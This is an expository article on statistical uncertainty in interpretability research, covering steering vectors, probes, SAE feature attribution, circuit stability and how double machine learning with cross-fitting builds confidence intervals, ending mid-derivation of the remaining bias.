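# Confidence intervals for concept effects in interpretability research: double machine learning, steering experiments and probes

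## Concept effects in language models, and the uncertainty that papers leave out

Interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One part of the field starts from a human concept, such as politeness or deception, and looks for the components of the network that correspond to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept-based interpretability. Such work often reports a number, usually a concept effect, which is how much an outcome changes when one concept in a text, or in the network's internal state, changes while other specified factors are held fixed.

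An estimate computed from one set of texts would differ on another set. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. Building one is routine when a researcher takes a fixed measurement on a random sample. It is harder for concept effects because parts of the measurement are also learned from data, including the direction in the network that stands for the concept, the automatic judge that scores the outcome, and the models that adjust for other features of the text. Double machine learning, a method from econometrics, deals with the adjustment models, but the direction and the judge need separate treatment. The method combines an estimating equation that is not very sensitive to small errors in the adjustment models (an orthogonal score) with a rule against applying a model to the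 data that trained it (cross-fitting).

### A politeness direction

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether politeness makes a chat model more willing to do what a user asks. The researcher writes 250 pairs of requests, identical except that one version is polite and the other curt. As the model processes a request it computes, at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers called activations. The researcher picks one layer, records the activations at the last token of each request, subtracts the curt version's from the polite version's, and averages over the n pairs:

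v = (1/n) Σ (a_polite − a_curt)

The vector v is a concept direction, which is a direction in activation space, learned from examples, that the researcher takes to represent the concept. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls this method Contrastive Activation Addition and also describes a simpler one, Activation Addition, that gets its vector from a single pair.

The researcher can use v to build a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from activations, by projecting a new request's activations onto v and setting a threshold. A good probe shows that polite and curt requests look different at that layer, but not that the model uses the difference. To test that, the researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the activations while it runs, so that a becomes a + αv for some chosen strength α. A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder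 (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned features. The researcher would search those features for one that is active on polite text. That direction also comes from data, but from a different and much larger set.

In the experiment, the researcher has the model answer each of 400 new requests once with steering and once without. A second language model judges whether each answer complies. Steering turns 80 refusals into compliant answers and 32 compliant answers into refusals, a net gain of 48 in 400. The researcher reports that politeness raises compliance by 12 percentage points.

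### What the interval is about

An estimand is the exact population quantity that an estimate and its interval are about. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge interpretability researchers to name theirs, because a probe and an intervention answer different questions even when both concern the same direction. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general form for intervention experiments: the average of a score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In the politeness study that is

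θ = E[compliance with αv added − compliance without it]

where the average runs over some population of requests, and v and α are the particular ones the researcher used. This is narrower than the sentence in the write-up, which seems to be about polite wording in general.

The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the study were repeated. Each request contributes a difference of +1, 0 or −1. The variance of those differences is 112/400 − 0.12², or about 0.27, so their standard deviation is about 0.52. Dividing that by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of about 0.026. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 7 to 17 points. Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which such an interval contains the true value, and a valid 95% interval has coverage of about 95%.

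The uncertainty a confidence interval covers depends on what would change if the study were repeated. In the calculation above, a repetition means 400 new requests with the same direction, layer, strength and judge. A colleague starting from scratch would write new pairs, get a somewhat different v and perhaps choose another layer. The interval from 7 to 17 does not include this variation.

### Six sources of uncertainty

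Of the sources of uncertainty, the standard error best accounts for the choice of test requests. Steering effects differ a good deal between prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular prompts. The standard error formula accounts for this variation as long as the requests are independent. If all 400 requests came from 20 templates, each template would form a cluster, a group of observations with a common source, and the formula could give an interval that is much too narrow.

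The examples used to compute the direction are also a sample, so the direction varies with the examples chosen. Braun measured this variation for 36 behaviour datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat by computing a reference vector from 500 pairs and comparing it with vectors from random subsets, 25 at each size. For most datasets the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. A cosine of 0.9 is still an angle of 26 degrees, and the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the comparison overstates the agreement. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt gave clearly different vectors that steered about equally well, so a change in the direction need not change the effect by as much. For a direction defined as the mean of the concept examples minus the mean of random examples, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that the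 variance falls as 1/N in the number N of random examples. The proof holds the concept examples fixed, so the uncertainty from sampling them is additional.

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same request can give different answers. With one answer per condition, the 400 differences already include this noise, so the standard error accounts for it.

A judge's random errors add noise, which the standard error reflects, but it does not reflect systematic errors. If the judge tends to count polite refusals as compliance, and steering makes refusals more polite, the same bias recurs in every repetition, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value. Simple scoring rules can also be biased. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) re-ran an experiment on how models plan rhymes, in which steering injects a word and a line counts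 as redirected if it ends in the injected word's rhyme group. Steering often put the injected word at the start of the line, and lines that merely repeated it were scored as successes. When the recount accounted for this, the effect changed sign.

A researcher who has chat logs instead of matched pairs needs fitted controls. Polite requests in the logs may be longer, or more often about homework, so the researcher has to separate the effect of politeness from the effects of length and topic. This takes a model that predicts compliance from length and topic, and perhaps another that predicts politeness. Statisticians call the functions these models estimate nuisance functions, because the analysis needs them only to estimate the effect. Errors in the fitted models shift that estimate, but the ordinary formula for its uncertainty leaves them out because it treats the functions as known.

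Finally, choices made after seeing results add uncertainty. A researcher who tries ten layers at five strengths each and reports the best of the fifty combinations has chosen partly on luck. The method for finding the direction is another such choice, and it can matter a lot. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) illustrates a case where the first principal component of the activations is nearly orthogonal to the best steering direction. The rule for when to stop also matters. Asiaee points out that researchers watch results come in, adjust the evaluation set and look for counterexamples, while the textbook interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

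Error bars in this literature mostly show a spread over prompts or a spread over random seeds.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error over test prompts | Spread over random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Which requests are in the test | Yes, if they are independent | Only if each seed draws new requests |
| Which pairs taught the direction | No | Only if each seed draws new pairs |
| Random sampling of outputs | Yes | Yes, if the seed governs generation |
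| Judge errors | Haphazard errors yes, a consistent lean no | Haphazard errors in part, a consistent lean no |
| Fitted controls | Not in general | Randomness in the fitting, but not in the data behind it |
| Choices made after seeing results | No | No |

Variation across seeds is harder to interpret. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), for instance, shows the standard deviation of its steering scores across seeds, which measures how much runs differ and is not a confidence interval for the effect. Papers also differ in what the seed controls, which may be the starting weights of a trained vector, the order of the data, the sampling of text, or the selection of prompts. The author checklist printed with *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has an item for stating which factors of variability the error bars capture.

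When a claim is about language models in general, the choice of model is another source of uncertainty. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared nine training seeds at each of four Pythia model sizes. Attention heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same stage of training across these models, but their position in the network was much less consistent.

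### How far results move under resampling and new settings

The most systematic evidence comes from circuit discovery, a neighbouring task in which researchers look for the small set of connections (edges) inside a model that produces a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a published discovery pipeline as an estimator and measures its variance. The pipeline scores each edge by approximating how the output would change if the edge carried its value from an altered prompt, averages the scores over a dataset, and keeps the top edges. The study ran it on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three standard tasks: identifying who receives an object in a short story, making a verb agree with its noun, and completing a date range with a later year.

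To simulate sampling error, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each resampled with replacement from the original, and repeated the whole pipeline on each. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index across models and tasks was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 with new datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases.

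Results varied widely around the averages. Under the bootstrap, GPT-2 small produced the same circuit every time on verb agreement, while the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits had an overlap of only 0.33 on the date task. Oddly, the circuits changed less with new data than with resampled old data. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. Alternatively, the bootstrap may exaggerate the instability, since a resample repeats some prompts and omits others. New data are closer to what a second research team would use, so 0.79 may be the better guide to replication.

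The circuits varied more with the settings than with the data. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two defensible configurations gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. When the researchers altered the prompts by adding random noise instead of swapping words, the circuit depended on how much noise they added.

These figures do not carry over directly to a steering effect. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small often has a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. Averaged over 100 independent prompts, that effect would have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Much of the instability arises later, when a cut-off includes or excludes edges based on small differences in score, and the fast approximation of the effect adds more noise. Averaging a concept effect over prompts involves no such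 cut-off, but researchers often use one to choose the layer or feature.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied the effect of settings further with a pre-registered grid of 15,840 analyses of one task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and each led to a statement about where in the network the behaviour sits and how spread out it is. The statements from two randomly chosen analyses differed 73.2% of the time. One of the two most common statements placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Fixing the seed, which in this study determines the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement rate by about 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it to 59.4%.

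Some of that disagreement is an artefact of circuit size, because the grid includes circuits from 10 to 10,000 edges. When size is held fixed and left out of the statement, the rate is 27.1%. These results cover one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. Mahale's interval for the 73.2% runs from 72.5% to 73.8%. It is also conditional on this grid of options, and a different grid could give a different rate.

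### What papers report

No published survey appears to count how often interpretability papers give confidence intervals. The view that they seldom do rests on reviewers' judgement and on examples. Méloux and colleagues write that circuit results rarely come with uncertainty estimates, and Asiaee writes that intervention experiments usually end in a point estimate. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. In the rhyme-planning replication, for example, the replicators had to reconstruct the original experiment's settings before they could compare results, because neither its steering strengths nor its baseline probabilities had been reported.

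In a related audit, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for a section stating the assumptions behind causal claims and found none in 10 hand-picked papers, then none in a set of 30. For the 30, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the result is weak evidence about the full texts. In a second audit, Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 186 claims from 50 papers and judged 53.5% of the gradable ones to be worded more strongly than the method allows. Their interval for that share, 44% to 63%, treats each paper as a cluster because claims from the same paper are not independent. Neither audit recorded whether the papers reported intervals.

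The nearest actual count comes from benchmarking research. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The share in interpretability research may be higher or lower. Some interpretability papers do report uncertainty. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of medical triage, gives 95% intervals for its intervention results and its probes' accuracy. For proportions it uses the Wilson method, a standard formula that accounts only for the sampling of cases.

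## Deciding which effect the interval is for

A researcher who has found a politeness direction can report a correlation, an adjusted effect, a steering result or a classifier's accuracy. These are different estimands, but each sounds like evidence that politeness affects the model's behavior, and papers often report one in the results and treat it as another in the conclusion. More data narrows the interval around the quantity the researcher estimated but doesn't bring that quantity closer to the others.

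### Four estimands

Write S for a concept score, such as the projection of a request's activations onto the direction, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the model complies. The association between them is the slope of the best-fitting line:

β = Cov(S, Y) / Var(S)

If the concept is either present or absent, this slope equals the difference between the average outcome with it and without it. The researcher has to learn only the score, and needs a sample of requests and outcomes but no intervention.

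The partial effect is the change in the outcome when the concept changes and the rest of the text stays the same. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, define it for a concept that a reader either perceives or does not, with Z standing for the other content that matters:

τ = E[Y(1, Z) − Y(0, Z)]

Here Y(1, Z) is the outcome a text would get with the concept and Y(0, Z) is the outcome it would get without it. The researcher observes at most one of these for each text, and so has to estimate the nuisance functions, which are the outcome given the other content and usually also the concept given that content. A researcher can try to intervene by rewriting the text, but it is hard to make a request politer without also making it longer or warmer. For a continuous score S, the usual estimand is the coefficient on S in a partially linear model, which adds a linear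 effect of the concept to a flexible function of the controls.

For the effect of a specified edit, let H be the activations on a prompt, F(H) the output that the rest of the model computes from them, and Δ(H) the change the researcher makes:

θ = E[F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)]

Steering adds the same vector Δ(H) on every prompt, whereas ablation removes a feature, so its Δ(H) depends on how active the feature was on that prompt. The researcher may have to learn the direction first, but can then run the edit on as many prompts as the budget allows.

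The accuracy of a probe with weights w and threshold t is the probability that its output matches the true label C:

accuracy = P(1[wᵀH > t] = C)

The researcher has to learn w and t from labelled examples and needs trustworthy labels for the test set. The formula includes neither an intervention nor the model's behaviour.

These quantities can differ widely in a single dataset, even if each has a narrow, valid interval. Suppose half the requests in some chat logs are about homework, and 80% of those are polite, compared with 20% of the rest. The model complies with 90% of homework requests and 50% of the others, regardless of wording. It therefore complies with 82% of polite requests and 58% of curt ones, so the association is 24 points, although the partial effect is zero. A probe might still detect politeness with 95% accuracy, and steering might still raise compliance by 12 points, because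 adding a vector to the activations is a different change from rewording the request.

### When the outcome function has to be estimated

If the outcome is the model's own output, the researcher already has F and can run it on any activations, including ones that no prompt would produce. If the output is a smooth number, such as the log-probability of a given answer, one backward pass also gives its slope in every direction. The researcher doesn't need to fit an outcome model, so the interval doesn't need to allow for fitting error. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts and, if the direction came from data, from the direction itself.

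A free-text answer scored by a judge is an intermediate case. The researcher can run the edit and score the result but cannot differentiate through sampled words, so they have to estimate the effect from repeated runs. Asiaee offers sequential intervals for this that stay valid as results come in.

A human reader's response allows neither. Each reader sees one version of a text, and nobody can compute what the same reader would have done with the other version. Neubrander and colleagues show that a researcher can still recover the partial effect from ordinary data, using

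τ = E_B[E(Y | T = 1, B) − E(Y | T = 0, B)]

where T marks whether the concept is present and B is a learned numerical representation of the text. In words, compare texts that have the same B but differ in the concept, then average over B. This requires four conditions:

- The concept comes in a single version, and one reader's outcome does not depend on what other readers saw.
- Among texts with the same other content and the same B, the presence of the concept carries no further information about how readers would respond.
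- B retains everything in the other content that affects the outcome.
- There is overlap, meaning that every value of B can occur both with and without the concept.

The conditions on B conflict in practice. A representation rich enough to capture the other content usually captures the polite words too, so no two texts with the same B differ in politeness.

Confounding can remain even when researchers generate the texts themselves. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a language model with SAE features to produce versions of a text that researchers could randomly assign to respondents. Random assignment makes the groups of readers comparable, but steering usually changes other features of the text along with the target. Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for text embeddings, after removing the target concept from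 them to preserve overlap. They validated the estimates in semi-synthetic simulations, which test the statistics but not the behaviour of real respondents. The method in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) learns a "deconfounder", a low-dimensional summary of the confounding features, from a generative model's internal representation of each text. With both methods, researchers still have to estimate the reader's response.

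If a language-model judge replaces the human readers, the researcher again has a function to query. The estimand is then an effect on the judge, and its interval covers the effect on people only if the judge and people respond alike.

### Encoded or used

A model encodes a concept if a probe can recover it from the activations, and uses the concept if changing that information changes what the model does. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces how researchers learned to test for each. Control tasks assign random labels to words to check whether a probe scores well merely by memorising each word's label. Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a concept by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring how much the model's performance changed.

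Recent work has found several concepts that pass tests for encoding but fail tests for use. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe on Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy. Ablation based on the probe changed the model's answer in only three cases, no more than an unrelated control did. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied a pattern from human risk-taking in a Gemma model and found that a linear readout worked but steering failed, though it leaves open whether the result is specific to Gemma or to tasks with numeric answers. Because a concept can pass one test and fail another, *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), an audit of how models handle geometric constraints in design sketches, measures decodability, behaviour, the influence of activations and steerability separately.

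A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have edited the wrong layer, made too small a change or found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses. A narrow interval around zero rules out only a large average effect of that particular edit.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims each result supports. If activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The activations could predict refusal because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both. If an edit changes the refusal rate, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism.

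### From a probe's coefficient to the effect of an edit

Researchers who work with SAEs usually look for features whose activity varies with a behaviour across ordinary prompts, and then steer or ablate the ones they find. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask what the search reveals about the effect of the edit. Their estimand is the intervention attribution, the first-order effect of a specified edit averaged over prompts:

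attribution = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Multiplying each entry by the edit to that activation and summing the products gives the predicted change in the output for one prompt.

In the opening example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A discovery score ranks one SAE feature first for this task and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature raises the probability to 0.353, while ablating the other raises it to 0.403, even though the edit for the top feature is four times as large. They chose the example afterwards, using a rule that required a gap in this direction, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

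**Observed activations are not enough to determine a steering effect.** Suppose two prompts have activations x₁ and x₂, and the steering direction v is at right angles to the line between them. Adding t·vᵀ(x − x₁) to the output function F(x), for any number t, leaves the outputs at both prompts unchanged, because the added term is zero there. Every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient that a researcher could compute from these observations also stays the same. But the effect of a unit step along v changes by t, so the observations are compatible with any effect.

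Guo and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever the average edit lies partly outside the span of the observed differences between activations. In their data, a group of comparable prompts has at most eleven members, so the differences span at most ten dimensions in a space of at least 768. The median share of a steering edit's length outside that span was about 99.9%. More prompts would widen the span. The proof also treats F as unknown, so F can have any slope in the directions the data don't cover. The result therefore applies only when a researcher relies on activation data alone, which is a good reason to use the model's weights if they are available, since they determine F and allow its gradient to be computed.

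**Three sources of disagreement.** To compare an association with an effect, the researchers turn the probe into a prediction. They regress the output on the feature's score and multiply the slope by the average amount the edit changes that score. They call the result the probe-implied change, and it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

probe-implied change − attribution = s + c − e

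The Stein residual s is the gap between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the average local slope. If H is −1 or 1 equally often and F(x) = x³, the line through the two points has slope 1, but the local slope is 3 at both. The residual is zero if F is a straight line or the activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

The omitted-variable term c arises when the score is correlated with activations that the edit does not change. Let H have two coordinates that are always equal, H = (X, X), and let the output be the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate fits a slope of 1, which implies that raising that coordinate by one will raise the output by one. But the edit changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same and the true effect is 0. A larger sample would not remove this error, because the probe's slope is 1 in the whole population.

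The last term, e, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient across prompts. It is zero for steering with a fixed vector. It matters for ablation, which makes a larger edit on prompts where the feature was more active. If H is 0 or 2 equally often, F(x) = x²/4, and the ablation sets H to zero, then the probe implies a change of −½ and the attribution is −1.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks covered factual recall, word puzzles, patterns given in the prompt and arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to estimate effects on the log-probability of the correct answer. They estimated these effects within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, because a probe fitted across groups mostly picked up differences between answers and lengths.

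For steering by one unit, the median attribution was between 2.8% and 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. Noisy coefficients could produce a small ratio even if the two quantities were equal, so the researchers simulated that case. The simulated medians exceeded the observed one in all 20,000 runs for every model. The evidence about individual features is weaker, because tests rejected equality for only 227 of 756 feature-task pairs.

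The researchers then ablated single features and compared the results with both predictions. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe's prediction in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance because it used only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In a related breakdown, the probe's prediction and the attribution had the same sign for 217 of the 331 pairs in which both were large enough to matter. Probes that averaged over all the tokens mostly avoided the zero predictions but still overstated the attribution several-fold. The evidence that the probe and the attribution differ in size is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ in sign.

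The attribution is a first-order quantity, so it may not match the effect of a full edit. In the ablation example above, full ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, an average change of −½. The probe happens to give exactly this value, while the attribution is too large by a factor of two.

The steering results show the same limit. Attribution matched the realised effect almost perfectly for small steps, but those steps changed the probability of the answer by a median of less than 0.1%, and any smooth function is nearly linear over such a short distance. When the step was five times a feature's maximum activation, the realised effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size for 65–74% of the features the discovery method selected. The feature ranked highest by attribution had the largest steering response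 in all 28 model-task combinations at small steps, but in only 5 at the largest step, where guessing would average about three. For steering at practical strengths, the researcher should run the edit and compute the interval for the realised effect.

Some of the study's intervals are also too narrow. In simulations with sparse activations like those of an SAE, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 82–84% of the time for the Stein residual, and 92–94% of the time for the ablation terms. The study's result covers one layer in each of four models, and Llama-3.1-8B contributed only 23 pairs.

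### Whether discovery scores are still useful

Guo and colleagues say that observational scores remain useful for finding candidate features, and some of their results support this. They used several rules to choose sets of up to ten features per task, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 model-task combinations. The advantage of attribution over the main discovery method was less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44 standardised units.

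*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gives a more favourable case. It first identified SAE features associated with in-context learning, then ablated them. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4 to 82 percentage points. In one combination, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

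Apart from prediction, the scores are also worth keeping because they help establish what a feature represents. Attribution finds features that change the output, but it does not establish that a feature represents politeness. That requires evidence that the feature's activity is associated with politeness.

How researchers compute the association also matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Ablating shared features flipped 13–27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features aligned only with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped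 1%.

Across five repeats the difference was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%. The researchers defined the shared group partly by sensitivity to the answer, so some advantage was to be expected. A selection based on both alignment and how active each feature was, without gradients, flipped 17.6%, so part of the weakness of the probe-aligned features came from ranking them by alignment alone.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examines geometric matching in a toy model whose true features are known. The usual test counts a feature as recovered if some SAE feature points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.90. The abstract reports that up to 77% of features passing this test in a degraded SAE were causally inert, meaning the matched SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present. But the 77% is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, and only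 one of those 17 passed the test. In a rerun with a deterministic pipeline, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the degraded SAE were inert, as were 2 of the 22 that passed in a good one. In GPT-2 small, with a looser cut-off of 0.5, one of seven was inert (95% Wilson interval about 3% to 51%).

Two true features can lie on one axis with opposite signs, and the SAE then learns a single feature for the axis that fires only on the positive side. This learned feature matches the true feature on the negative side almost perfectly, but ablating it has no effect on that true feature. In the five cases Bal found, steering along the same direction with the sign reversed moved the target 143 to 310 times as much as the average of the other features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise treats reading from the activations and writing to them as distinct operations. A researcher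 who wants to both monitor and steer a concept needs a separate estimate for each.

### Matching the claim to the estimand

The wording of a claim usually shows which estimand it needs. None of the four estimands alone can support the claims in the last two rows.

| Claim | Estimand | What the researcher has to learn | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite requests get more compliance in these logs | Association: Cov(S, Y) / Var(S) | The concept score | None needed |
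| Polite wording changes how readers respond, other content being equal | Partial effect: E[Y(1, Z) − Y(0, Z)] | The outcome given the other content, and usually the concept given that content | Only approximate, by rewriting or steering the text |
| Adding this vector at this layer and strength raises compliance | Edit effect: E[F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)] | The direction, if it came from data | Yes, on the model itself |
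| A small push along this feature raises the log-probability of the answer | Attribution: E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)], the first-order edit effect | The direction, if it came from data | Yes, or one backward pass per prompt |
| Politeness is decodable at this layer | Probe accuracy: P(1[wᵀH > t] = C) | The probe and its threshold | None needed |
| The model uses politeness when it decides whether to comply | Effect of an edit that removes politeness, with evidence that the edit leaves other concepts alone | The direction, and the edit's side effects | Yes, but its selectivity needs a separate test |
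| This feature is the mechanism behind compliance | None of the four | An account of the alternatives, including other routes to the same output | Many edits, across varied conditions |

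## How double machine learning builds a confidence interval

Double machine learning (DML) gives a confidence interval for the partial effect, even though the researcher has to learn from data how to adjust for the rest of the text. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) set out the general method in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* and proved that its intervals are valid under certain conditions.

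Suppose a researcher has chat logs and wants to know how much polite wording raises a compliance score when length and topic stay the same. Let Y be the compliance score, D the politeness score and X the controls, here length and topic. The usual starting point is a partially linear model:

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

D = m(X) + V

The concept effect is θ. The function g(X) describes how length and topic affect compliance, and m(X) is the average politeness of requests with a given length and topic. V is the part of politeness that length and topic do not predict, and ε is the remaining variation in compliance. By assumption, V averages zero at every value of X, and ε averages zero at every combination of X and D.

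### Two biases from a learned adjustment

The obvious approach is to learn g, subtract the prediction ĝ(X) from Y, and regress what is left on D:

θ̂ = Σ D(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ D²

Write δg = ĝ(X) − g(X) for the error in the learned function. Even if ĝ came from a separate dataset, the estimate in a large sample is off by

−E[D·δg] / E[D²] = −E[m(X)·δg] / E[D²]

The two expressions are equal because V averages to zero at every X, which leaves only the predictable part of D. This bias is first order, meaning it is proportional to δg, so halving the error in ĝ only halves the bias.

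The bias would disappear if δg were unrelated to m(X), but there is little reason to expect that. Machine-learning methods regularise, meaning they shrink or smooth their predictions to keep them stable, which leaves systematic errors. If homework requests are both politer and easier to comply with, and ĝ understates the effect of topic, the regression attributes the difference to politeness. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that these errors typically shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2), the rate at which the standard error shrinks. With more data, the bias therefore grows relative to the standard error, and coverage gets worse. In their simulation, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had to learn a smooth function of a few variables, which should have been easy, but the estimates still clustered well away from the true value.

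A second bias arises when the researcher applies a model to the same observations that trained it. A flexible model partly memorises its training data, so its prediction for a request moves towards that request's own Y, including the part of Y that politeness caused. Suppose that, on every training case, the model's prediction of Y from X lies 20% of the way from the ideal prediction to the observed Y. The residuals are then 20% too small, and regressing them on the unpredicted part of politeness gives 0.16 when the true effect is 0.2. The standard error is also 20% too small, so the interval is too narrow as well as centred too low.

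Using the same data to train the learner and estimate the effect can bias the estimate, even when the learner is accurate on new data. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an example in which the learner's error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2), but the bias still grows relative to the standard error.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

DML deals with the first bias by predicting the concept as well as the outcome. Let ℓ(X) = E[Y|X] be the expected outcome given the controls alone. Averaging the first equation of the model at a given X shows that ℓ(X) = θm(X) + g(X), and subtracting this from Y leaves

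Y − ℓ(X) = θ(D − m(X)) + ε

So θ is the slope from regressing the part of compliance that the controls don't predict on the part of politeness that they don't predict. In ordinary linear regression, this gives exactly the same coefficient as including the controls in the regression (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026, *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*). DML replaces the linear predictions with machine-learned ones. Learning ℓ or m is an ordinary prediction task, but g is awkward to learn directly because its target is the outcome minus an effect that the researcher doesn't yet know.

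The corresponding score for one request is

ψ = [Y − ℓ(X) − θ(D − m(X))] · (D − m(X))

and the estimate is the value of θ that makes its average zero. An orthogonal score is one whose mean does not change, to first order, when the nuisance functions are slightly wrong. To check this, replace ℓ with ℓ + λδℓ, or m with m + λδm, and differentiate the mean of ψ at λ = 0:

- in the direction of ℓ: −E[δℓ·V] = 0
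- in the direction of m: E[δm·(θV − ε)] = 0

Both derivatives vanish because δℓ and δm depend only on X, while V and ε have mean zero at every X. The naive approach uses the score (Y − g(X) − θD)·D. Its derivative is −E[δg·D] = −E[δg·m(X)], which is the same first-order bias as before.

### The procedure, fold by fold

Cross-fitting deals with the second bias. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Split the n requests at random into K folds.
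2. Set one fold aside and train two models on the others, one predicting Y from X and one predicting D from X.
3. Apply both models to the fold set aside and record the residuals, Ỹ = Y − ℓ̂(X) and D̃ = D − m̂(X).
4. Repeat with each of the other folds, so that every request has two residuals from models trained without it.
5. Pool the residuals and compute θ̂ = Σ D̃Ỹ / Σ D̃².
6. Compute σ̂² = [(1/n) Σ D̃²(Ỹ − θ̂D̃)²] / [(1/n) Σ D̃²]². The 95% interval is θ̂ ± 1.96·σ̂/√n.

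The variance formula is the standard one for a regression whose noise variance may differ between observations. It has no term for the error in ℓ̂ and m̂. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that, if the learners are accurate enough, the estimate behaves in large samples as if the researcher had known both functions, so the formula is correct without that term.

They also describe averaging slopes computed separately in each fold, but recommend pooling because a single denominator is more stable. They found that four or five folds worked better than two. Ahrens and colleagues suggest five or ten, and more if the sample is very small. If several requests share a template, the researcher should keep all of them in the same fold and use standard errors clustered by template. The estimate also depends a little on the random split, so researchers usually repeat the procedure with different splits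 and combine the results.

### The bias that remains

Orthogonality removes only the first-order effect of nuisance errors. To find what is left, write the residuals in terms of the errors: D̃ = V − δm and Ỹ = θV + ε − δℓ. In a large sample the slope is then

E[D̃Ỹ] / E[D̃²] = (θE[V²] + E[δm·δℓ]) / (E[V²] + E[δm²])

The other products average zero because, with cross-fitting, the errors in the learned functions are independent of V and ε in the fold set aside. Subtracting θ gives

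bias = (E[δm·δℓ] − θE[δm²]) / (E[V²] + E[δm²])

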